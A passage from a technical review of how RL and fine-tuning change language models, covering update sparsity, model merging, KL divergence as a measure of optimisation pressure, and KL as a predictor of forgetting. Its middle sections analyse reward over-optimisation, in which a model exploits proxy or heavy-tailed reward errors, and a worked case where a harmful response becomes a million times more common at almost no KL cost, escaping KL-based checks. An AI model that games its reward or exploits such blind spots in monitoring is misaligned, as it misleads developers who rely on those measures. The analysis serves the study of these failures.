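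The restricted models scored slightly higher than the originals, though differences this small could be due to chance. With PRIME, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the original. With DPO, it averaged 41.9% over five tests, compared with 40.3%. The restricted models also ended with mostly the same weights as the originals, with 94.0% identical for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

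Those percentages overstate the match. Roughly 80% of the weights match automatically, because they had barely changed in the first run and were frozen in the second. Among the weights that the second run could change, about a third ended at a different value with DPO, and over 40% with PRIME.

Mukherjee and colleagues add that all the weights match if the tolerance is 0.0001 instead of 0.00001. This test is weak because the learning rates are so low. The PRIME run took about 3,500 steps (15 passes over roughly 15,000 problems in batches of 64) at a learning rate of half a millionth. If each step made one update in a random direction, a weight would end only about 0.00003 from its starting value. Many weights in the untrained base model might therefore match those in the trained model within the same tolerance.

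The selection also used the result of the full run. Zhu and colleagues instead chose the weights before training, using only the base model. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with RL and averaged its scores on four mathematics benchmarks:

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Score after 320 steps | Score after 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
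| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the worst result, about 1.5 points below training an equal number of non-principal weights. It also moved the output distribution away from the base model more slowly. This agrees with the second gate, but large weights also take longer to change in the bf16 model that generates the responses.

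Training the random selection of weights scored within about two points of training all of them, and within 1.5 points of training the selection that Zhu and colleagues' theory recommends. These differences are not very reliable. After 320 steps, training the small weights alone scored half a point higher than training a larger set that included all of them. RL can evidently reach similar performance by changing many different sets of weights, not only the set that changes in a normal run.

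### Why different runs change the same weights

Mukherjee and colleagues' best argument for a real subnetwork is that separate runs change many of the same weights. The table compares pairs of runs from the same base model. The overlap expected by chance is the share of all weights that changed in the second run.

| What differed between the runs | Weights changed in the first run that also changed in the second | Expected by chance |
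|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 60.5% | 36.7% |
| Training data | 67.1% | 36.7% |
| Seed, data and training method | 59.1% | 23.0% |

Zhu and colleagues found a similar overlap among five RL runs. In one layer, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either run of a pair changed in both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

These chance levels assume that every weight is equally likely to change, but small weights change more easily. Suppose that half the weights are small and have a 60% chance of changing in any run, while the other half are large and have a 10% chance. Each run would then change 35% of the weights, but two unrelated runs would share 53% of their changes because both mostly change small weights. A fairer baseline would compare weights of the same size.

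Hu and colleagues found the same persistence within a single run. By the tenth transfer, 72% to 77% of the changed positions had changed in an earlier one. They describe these as a "hot" subspace of frequently updated weights, but the overlap could also come from very small weights, which would change at nearly every step.

Update sparsity therefore measures how many weights have not yet moved far enough to cross a rounding threshold. It is high when steps are short and partly cancel. The weights that do cross are in similar places from run to run because their locations depend heavily on the base model. Sparsity does not measure how many weights the new behaviour can do without, and it is not a good measure of training pressure because a different learning rate or number format can change it almost completely.

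### Merging sparse updates

If each RL run changed only the weights that its new skill needed, two RL models should be easy to combine. Developers often merge models by averaging their weights or by adding their updates to a shared base model. Sparse updates should rarely interfere, because few weights would change in both runs.

Wu and colleagues found the opposite when they merged two 7-billion-parameter RL models with several standard methods and tested the results on GSM8K. Every merged model scored below the average of the original two. When they merged two SFT models, every method beat the average, but those models had low scores to begin with and so had more room to improve.

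Wu and colleagues then compared the updates of two RL models layer by layer, first for a pair with 1.5 billion parameters each and then for a pair with 7 billion. In both pairs, the updates were almost perpendicular. The researchers describe them as spread far apart in weight space, but this can refer only to their directions, because two perpendicular updates of length d end about 1.4d apart, and RL updates are usually very short.

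Perpendicular updates can still change the same weights. For example, an update that raises two weights by 1 is perpendicular to one that raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The overlap in positions and the lack of overlap in direction are both expected if weight size largely determines which weights change, while each run moves them in its own direction.

This may also explain why merging failed. Averaging two models keeps what their updates have in common but halves the unrelated parts. If two RL updates are almost perpendicular, the merged model has each of them at about half strength. Other merging methods keep more of each update, but they produce a combination of changes that neither model had during training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the runs found different ways of solving the same problems. That is plausible, but random movement in the weights would also make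 the updates almost perpendicular, so comparing only their directions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

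## KL divergence as a measure of optimisation pressure

Best-of-n sampling improves a model's answers without changing its weights. The model writes n responses to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Choosing the best of 10,000 responses puts heavy optimisation pressure on the output, but weight distance, rank and sparsity can't measure this pressure. KL divergence depends only on the outputs, so it can be used to compare best-of-n with RL.

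RL from human feedback gave researchers another reason to measure output distance. Its reward usually comes from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict which of two responses people prefer. The reward model's scores become less reliable as the outputs move away from the kind of text it was trained on, so it helps to know how far they have moved. Estimating KL also takes little extra computation because it needs only the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models give to sampled text. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, note that researchers commonly compare alignment methods by plotting reward against KL from the base model.

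### The KL-penalised objective

The usual objective subtracts a multiple of the whole-response reverse KL from the average reward:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

Here r is the reward for response y to prompt x, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model could represent any distribution, the best one would be

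$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this equation for p_base and substitute it into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β KL(p‖p*). The first term does not depend on p, and the second is zero only when p equals p*.

In this idealised setting, 1/β is a reasonable measure of pressure, because it sets how strongly the reward reshapes the base distribution. KL is a result of that pressure, and it also depends on the base model. Suppose that a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the base model is right 10% of the time. The solution then gives:

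| β | Correct answers | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 2.30 |

The pressure rises tenfold between the last two rows, but the KL hardly changes. The KL cannot exceed −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats, because the base model is already right 10% of the time and only has to stop giving wrong answers. If it were right 90% of the time, the limit would be 0.11 nats. A low KL can therefore mean either that the training pressure was weak or that the base model had little left to change, as with the silent groups in GRPO.

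### The KL of best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n has a well-known formula for KL. Rank all possible responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1. A single response from the base model is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, while the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at rank u. The KL between these two distributions is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of n responses beats a fresh response from the base model at most n/(n+1) of the time, which is 94% for n = 16. So 1.8 nats can be enough to win nearly every comparison. The KL grows slowly with n, reaching only 8.2 nats at n = 10,000.

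Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which many researchers treated as exact, is an upper bound. The derivation assumes that each response has a negligible probability. If a model can give only two answers, each with probability one half, best-of-n makes the better one almost certain as n grows, but the KL never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps increasing. The same limit applies to a mathematics model that is right half the time, however many ways it can word its answers, if responses are selected only for correctness and ties are broken at random.

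The formula is usually accurate for long, varied responses. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n−1)δ. With n = 16 and δ at one in a million, the error is less than 0.0005 nats.

### Proxy and gold rewards

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) provide the standard evidence for KL as a measure of optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how far a developer can optimise against an imperfect reward model before the answers get worse. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised GPT-3 models against each proxy, using best-of-n or RL, and measured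 the gold reward.

The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are erratic, and with n = 30,000 it chose a pothole, which had an even higher gold score than the sponge. The averages over many questions followed smooth curves.

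Gao and colleagues wrote these curves in terms of d = √KL. A simple case shows why the square root is natural. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the solution to the penalised objective raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). The gain is therefore σ√(2·KL), which is a straight line when plotted against d. With a proxy, the gold reward falls below such a line. The fitted curves, with constants a and b that differ between the methods, were:

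| | Best-of-n | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward gained | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·ln d) |
| Value of d at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
| KL at which the gain has vanished | 4 times the KL at the peak | 7.4 times the KL at the peak |

The last two rows follow from the first by calculus. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), then tested it by running best-of-n up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The curve predicted the new results well. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold reward peaked later and higher.

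Within one method, KL measured optimisation well, and it predicted the peak in gold reward better than the number of RL steps did. When a 6-billion-parameter model replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger model reached a lower KL in the same number of steps.

KL divergence was a poor measure for comparing optimisation pressure between methods. RL reached a given gold reward at a much higher KL than best-of-n did, and its gold reward also started to fall at a much higher KL. Without a KL penalty, KL in RL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. For small updates, KL is proportional to the square of the distance moved in a given direction, so a steady drift of the weights would produce this growth. Under a random walk, KL would grow only in proportion to the number of steps. The approximation may not hold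 over such a long run, but the pattern suggests that the training had a consistent direction.

The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward. They suggest the proxy reward as another measure of optimisation, since both methods directly increase it. The methods still differed, as RL had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first and later reached a higher peak gold reward.

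Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. At a given KL, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward than runs without one, but the same gold reward. For gold reward, adding the penalty was therefore like stopping early, since both left the run at a smaller KL. The researchers warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. All these experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, and measured gold reward with a model that can itself differ from human judgement.

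### Later versions of the curve

DPO can over-optimise even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two similar methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones. The models' win rate generally rose with KL and then fell. In runs with a weak KL constraint, it peaked after the models had trained on about a quarter of the data.

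Gao and colleagues' RL curve fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in √KL, the best-of-n form, fitted about as well as the RL curve. The data therefore support a hump-shaped relationship with √KL but are not enough to tell which of the two curves is right.

β was not a reliable measure of pressure in these experiments either. With the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the larger ones and performed worse, while IPO generally ended at a lower KL than DPO. A small KL budget did not guarantee a subtle change: Rafailov and colleagues found that the models' preferences among responses depended more on length when the budget was small. They suggest that a model with little capacity or KL to use will rely on simple features.

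In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the law. In their theoretical model, rewards are normally distributed and a developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses. If K is the KL budget and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt, then

$$\text{gain in reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

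The part with K gives the straight line in √KL described earlier. The other part arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is only about σ√(2 ln N) above the average. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1, the limit is 13.3 nats. KL beyond this limit cannot increase the reward the data can support.

A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the peak gold reward for each amount. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, ln M explained 99.0% and √M explained 80.3%. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest proxy's results slightly better than √(ln M) did. The larger proxies supported √(ln M) more clearly when the labels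 were noiseless.

These experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates the solution to the penalised objective, rather than training a model with RL. Both methods stay close to the minimum KL needed for a given reward, so the results do not show how much KL an RL run would need.

### Why equal KL does not mean equal pressure

A short identity shows what goes wrong when KL is used to compare methods. For a given prompt and reward function, take any tuned distribution p, and let p* be the solution to the penalised objective that has the same average reward. Then

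$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p^*)$$

The first term on the right is the least KL that could have produced this reward. The second is the KL from changes that didn't raise the reward, such as a new writing style that the reward function ignores. Beirami and colleagues cite later work showing that best-of-n has a nearly optimal trade-off between reward and KL in the limit, so its second term is small. In RL the second term can be large. If the wording drifts by 0.01 nats per token in ways that don't affect the reward, this adds 5 nats of KL over a 500-token response, which is more than the total KL of best-of-100.

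Two models with a KL divergence of 10 nats may therefore have received very different amounts of pressure from the reward. Gao and colleagues agree and advise against using KL to compare how much different algorithms optimise. They add that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially while keeping KL small.

### Which tokens change

*Sparse but Critical* found that RL leaves next-token probabilities almost unchanged at most positions in a response. Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after RL, using the RL models' responses to AIME 2024 problems. One RL model came from DAPO, the other from SimpleRL, a project that used GRPO. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of token positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for the SimpleRL model. DAPO has no KL penalty, so this pattern can occur without one. SFT on the same base model changed many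 more positions.

Meng and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two models from the average of their two distributions. It is symmetric, and because it cannot exceed ln 2, a few extreme tokens cannot dominate the average over tokens. They also left out the unlikely tokens that the sampling settings would exclude. If one model then keeps a token that the other excludes, KL can be infinite, but Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite.

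Part of the concentration reflects how predictable text is. The base model was already confident at most of the unchanged positions, and many of these positions held digits, operators or other parts of an equation, such as the "4" in "2 + 2 = 4", which no sensible training would change. The changes were largest on average near the start of a response, which fits Cai and colleagues' finding that the first 20 tokens account for much of the gain from RL. Even where the models differed clearly, the RL model's most likely token was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

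To test whether these few positions matter, Meng and colleagues generated each response with one model, but took the next token from the other model whenever the two models' next-token distributions differed by more than a threshold. After a set number of these swaps, the first model finished the response alone. The table shows roughly how many swaps it took to recover the RL model's accuracy or to remove its gain, not counting swaps that left the token unchanged.

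| Test and RL model | RL tokens added to the base model's text | Accuracy | Base tokens added to the RL model's text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
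| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps increased, so the gain did not depend on a single token. Most of the base model's replacements were reasonable, and many looked interchangeable with the originals to a human reader.

Some of this result is guaranteed, because if the second model chose every token where the two differ, the mixture would be the second model. The experiment's finding is that so few tokens are enough. But the small number of tokens understates how much RL taught the model, because the RL model also has to examine every position to find the ones worth changing. Changing thirty-eight tokens at positions chosen without its help might have much less effect.

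Averaging KL divergence over tokens can hide where the change is. Suppose a 1,000-token response has a KL of 0.5 nats at each of 40 positions and zero elsewhere. The mean is 0.02 nats per token and the total is 20 nats. A model with a KL of 0.02 nats at every token would have the same mean and total.

### A rare behaviour at almost no cost

Concentration in a few responses is harder to see than concentration in a few tokens. Suppose that a base model gives some harmful response once in a billion answers, and that training raises this to once in a thousand while making all other responses slightly less likely in proportion. Then

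$$\text{reverse: } 0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-9}} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{1 - 10^{-9}} \approx 0.0138 - 0.0010 \approx 0.013$$

$$\text{forward: } 10^{-9} \ln\frac{10^{-9}}{0.001} + (1 - 10^{-9}) \ln\frac{1 - 10^{-9}}{0.999} \approx 0.001$$

The harmful response is now a million times more common. In a service that answers a million questions a day, it would go from appearing about once in three years to a thousand times a day. Yet the reverse KL is only 0.013 nats, about a fifteenth of the KL divergence produced by picking the better of two responses. Forward KL is smaller still, because the base model almost never gives the harmful response.

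KL is low because it averages the log-ratio over all responses, and 999 in 1,000 are practically unchanged. It also depends only weakly on how rare the behaviour was before training. If the base model had produced it once in a billion billion answers, the reverse KL would still be 0.034 nats.

### When reward errors have heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty cannot rule out that training on a reward could find such changes if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

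Suppose the reward exceeds its true value by more than t in a share 1/t² of base responses. A model could produce such responses in a share 10/t of its answers and behave normally otherwise. This raises the average reward by at least about 10 whatever t is, because a larger t makes these responses rarer but raises the score of each. The reverse KL is about (10/t)·ln(10t), minus a small correction, which gives roughly 0.08 nats for t = 1,000 and 0.00015 for t = 1,000,000. The model can therefore gain a large reward for almost no KL, with no improvement in its true quality.

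This strategy fails when errors are light-tailed. For example, if the share of errors above t is e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is. Kwa and colleagues also prove that weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality is light-tailed and has no upper bound. They think this independence is unlikely in practice.

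The theorem shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training would find it. A reader of a companion post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, objected that RL would have to sample the extreme responses to learn from them, and that developers could easily spot the outlying rewards. The post originally described these models as impossible to distinguish from the base model, but now describes them as difficult to distinguish. The remaining concern is future training methods whose rewards are harder for people to inspect.

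Current reward models also seem fairly safe from this failure. Kwa and colleagues examined two, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found rewards mostly consistent with light tails, though one test was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. The highest-scoring one was only about two points above the average response, and the base model's probability of writing it was around e⁻¹³⁴⁰. Producing it in 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points.

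That result also limits how widely the rare-behaviour example applies. An exact string of nonsense can be so improbable that even a small increase in its probability requires a large KL divergence. A probability of one in a billion is more plausible for a kind of behaviour that the model can express in many ways.

The companion post gives two remedies. The first is to bound the reward, which a right-or-wrong reward already does, since behaviour in one answer out of 1,000 can change the average reward by at most 0.001. The second is to cap how many times more likely any response can become. That ratio is a million in the example above, so a cap of 100 would have blocked the change, even though it barely raises the average KL.

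### Estimating KL in practice

A reported KL divergence depends on the prompts used to measure it. Beirami and colleagues define it for each prompt and then average over a chosen set. If training changes a model only on requests for medical advice, where the KL divergence is 5 nats, then a set with 1% such requests gives an average of 0.05 nats, and a set of mathematics problems gives zero.

The choice of KL direction often depends on which text is available. RL training generates many responses from the tuned model, so RL software usually reports reverse KL. DPO trains on fixed responses, and Rafailov and colleagues point out that if the base model first had SFT on the preferred responses, the average fall in those responses' log-probability during DPO approximates forward KL. In their experiments, win rates also rose and then fell as this quantity increased, so that pattern did not depend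 on the direction, although the rare-behaviour example shows that other conclusions can.

In that example, sampling noise is worst for the changes that matter most. An ordinary response has a log-ratio of −0.001 and the harmful one 13.8. If a developer samples 100 responses from the tuned model, there is a 90% chance that none is harmful. The estimate is then −0.001 instead of 0.013, and the developer might reasonably treat it as zero.

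*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* offers a partial solution. Its estimator calculates the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position in a sampled response, then adds up the results. It has the same expected value as the simple method but less noise. In the three-token example from the first section, one sampled log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.53 nats around a true value of 0.23, while the exact calculation has no noise.

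This estimator would also detect the harmful response if it began with a distinctive first token, because it includes tokens that the model did not sample. It would miss a response that starts normally and turns harmful only after an unusual phrase, unless one of the samples contained that phrase. Cutting off unlikely tokens, as in *Sparse but Critical*, could remove even the distinctive first token, since its probability is only 0.001.

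Comparing per-token figures with whole-response figures can also mislead. The 1.8 nats for best-of-16 is the total for a whole response, whatever its length. An RL run with a KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token may seem to have changed the model less, but over a 500-token response its total is 5 nats, almost three times as much.

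## KL divergence from the base model as a predictor of forgetting

A model trained to solve mathematics problems may become worse at following instructions or writing code. Developers cannot test every earlier ability, so a way to predict forgetting from the new task alone would be valuable. Shenfeld and colleagues claim that KL divergence from the base model, measured on prompts from the new task, predicts forgetting. They also argue that RL forgets less than SFT because it reaches solutions with a smaller KL. Their evidence is strong for a toy network and fairly good for a 3-billion-parameter language model, but later studies of language models have found a much less consistent relationship.

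### Forgetting after SFT and RL

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in a simulator. SFT and RL used the same prompts for each language task. For SFT, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions and GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers. RL used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, so if the RL-trained model stayed close to its base, a penalty was not the reason.

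They measured forgetting in the language model with six unrelated benchmarks, covering common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), general knowledge (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), instruction following (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval). They also tested whether the robot could still open and close drawers.

A lightly trained model forgets little but also learns little, so the researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs that each method could reach. With RL, scores on old tasks barely changed as accuracy on the new task rose, but with SFT they fell. The fall was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss. SFT on the chemistry questions gave the same trade-off with 7B and 14B models, so a larger model did not avoid the problem.

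### A toy task with many right answers

Training language models with RL hundreds of times would cost too much, so Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause of forgetting in a small image classifier. In their task, ParityMNIST, the network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must answer with any digit that matches it in being even or odd. For a picture of a 4, the correct answers are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. They first trained the network on 500 pictures of digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing.

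Many different output distributions solve this task. Suppose that the base network is right 90% of the time on an even digit, and consider two ways to reach 99.9%:

| | Base | Tuned, spread out | Tuned, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of label 0 | 18% | 19.98% | 99.82% |
| Probability of each other even label | 18% | 19.98% | 0.02% |
| Probability of each odd label | 2% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
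| Forward KL from base (nats) | – | 0.37 | 5.05 |
| Reverse KL from base (nats) | – | 0.10 | 1.70 |

One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another split the even digits between the labels 0 and 4, and the odd digits between the labels 1 and 5. SFT pulls the network towards whichever labels its dataset contains, whereas RL rewards both solutions equally.

Shenfeld and colleagues collected about 500 fine-tuned networks for each training method, including copies saved during training. When they plotted forgetting against forward KL on the digit task, the RL networks and both kinds of SFT network fell on the same curve. A quadratic in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The same kind of fit explained 71% in the language models, and the researchers attribute the remaining variation to noise in estimating KL and accuracy.

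They also tested other predictors, but the comparison below covers only the toy network:

| Predictor of forgetting | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| L2 distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Change in internal activations, L2 | 0.55 |
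| Change in internal activations, L1 | 0.52 |

Sparsity and rank have no values, because the updates were not sparse in float32 and had full rank under every training method.

Training time cannot fully explain the correlation between KL and forgetting. Both tend to grow as training continues, so some correlation is expected, but weight distance also grows and predicted forgetting much less well.

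The toy network may still exaggerate the relationship, because it uses the same ten outputs for the ten digits and the ten kinds of clothing. Training it to answer every digit with 0 or 1 suppresses the other eight outputs. It may suppress them for clothing as well, which would directly damage performance on the old task. A language model also uses one vocabulary for all its tasks, but changing how it solves equations has no such direct effect on, for example, its answers to common-sense questions.

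### Separating the data from the training method

If KL determines forgetting, SFT should forget little when its examples are close to what the base model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in ParityMNIST by taking the base network's probabilities for each image, removing the wrong labels and rescaling the rest. The result, which they call the oracle distribution, is the fully accurate distribution closest to the base network. SFT on labels drawn from it forgot even less than RL. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

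These tests show that avoiding forgetting does not require RL's objective, but they do not isolate the effect of KL. The oracle labels also keep all ten outputs in use, which alone could protect performance on the clothing task.

On the chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues tried to separate two features of RL: it trains on the model's own current responses, and it lowers the probability of wrong ones. They compared four methods:

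| Source of responses | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Outside | SFT | SimPO, a preference method |

Both methods that used the model's own responses forgot less and had a smaller KL at the same accuracy. SimPO behaved much like SFT, although it also learned from wrong answers. These results conflict with an explanation in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). Lai, Zhao and colleagues also found that RL forgets less but, according to Shenfeld and colleagues, attributed this to learning from negative examples.

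Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached the same conclusion about on-policy data with more models. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, then tested each model on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety benchmarks. The table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on the others for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

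| New task | SFT, gain / loss | REINFORCE, gain / loss | GRPO, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE forgot little even though it uses the plain reward instead of GRPO's advantage, which suggests that the advantage is not what protects old abilities. But REINFORCE also learned less than SFT, so this comparison is less fair. GRPO on Countdown is better evidence, because it learned more than twice as much as SFT with no measurable forgetting. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following.

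Training on a model's own answers can limit forgetting even if they come from a slightly older version of the model. Chen and colleagues had two Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass through the data. Ordinary SFT on these answers caused little or no forgetting and reached accuracy similar to or better than that of SFT on outside answers. Models still forgot a lot when they were trained on correct answers that the initial model had written before training.

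### Why on-policy training tends to stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the smaller KL. Suppose there are finitely many responses and each is either right or wrong. Let S be the set of right responses, and let p(S) be the probability that the current model p gives one of them. For any distribution q that is always right,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \ln p(S)$$

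The last term does not depend on q, so the closest such distribution is p(·|S), which is what remains after discarding the model's wrong responses. A policy-gradient step moves the model towards this distribution. The theorem states that repeating this process leads to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \,\in\, \text{always right}} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

where the minimum covers only distributions that the model can represent.

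The proof needs strong assumptions. The distributions the model can represent must form an exponential family, which roughly means that their log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalising term. At least one of these distributions must give only correct responses. Each round must move the model to the representable distribution closest to p(·|S), or near enough that the total error over all rounds is finite. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally form an exponential family. The proof also assumes that every response keeps some probability. Strictly, this rules out a model that is always right, so the result only makes sense as a limit.

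Ordinary training takes one small step and then samples again, so it may not reach the always-right distribution closest to the base model. Suppose the base model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. The closest always-right distribution gives the two correct answers 75% and 25% of the time. If training adjusts a separate score for each answer by following the exact gradient of the success rate, the more common correct answer gains faster. By the time the success rate reaches 99%, the two correct answers have probabilities of about 95% and 4%.

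The reverse KL is then 1.02 nats, and the minimum for that success rate is 0.86. SFT on a dataset containing only the rarer correct answer would reach about 2.2 nats at a 99% success rate. So the theorem is not exact for this kind of training, but the model still tends to stay close to the base. The theorem is also about reverse KL, whereas forward KL predicted forgetting better, though only slightly in the toy network.

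Chen and colleagues instead represent a model's behaviour as a probability curve with one hump for old abilities and another for the new task. In their simulation, an SFT-like objective stretched the new hump towards the target and took probability from the old one, which reduced the overlap with the old behaviour by 0.12. An RL-like objective moved the new hump and left the old one almost unchanged. RL's advantage disappeared when the model had only one hump, and RL also began to cause forgetting when the new target was further away.

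Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the same picture mathematically. If the old and new humps do not overlap and the model gives the old one a share β, the SFT loss on new data contains the term

$$\ln\frac{1}{1-\beta}$$

which is smallest when β is zero. SFT therefore removes the old behaviour even if the model already represents both perfectly. Their RL objective instead minimises the reverse KL to a target that includes a fixed share of old behaviour, and it keeps that share.

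This comparison is partly circular, because the RL target contains the old behaviour and the SFT target does not. When Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan add a share λ of old examples to the SFT data, the model keeps a share λ of the old behaviour. The forgetting therefore seems to come more from the missing data than from the direction of the KL. They also find that SDFT, a self-distillation method in which a demonstrator guides the model's own outputs to produce the teacher, keeps the old behaviour if the demonstrator has enough influence.

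The picture also fits less well when abilities are used on different prompts. A language model has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, so raising the probability of one chemistry answer does not automatically lower the probability of an answer about programming.

### The relationship in other language models

Chen and colleagues checked the KL claim on their two smallest models, using 100 prompts from each new task to estimate forward KL:

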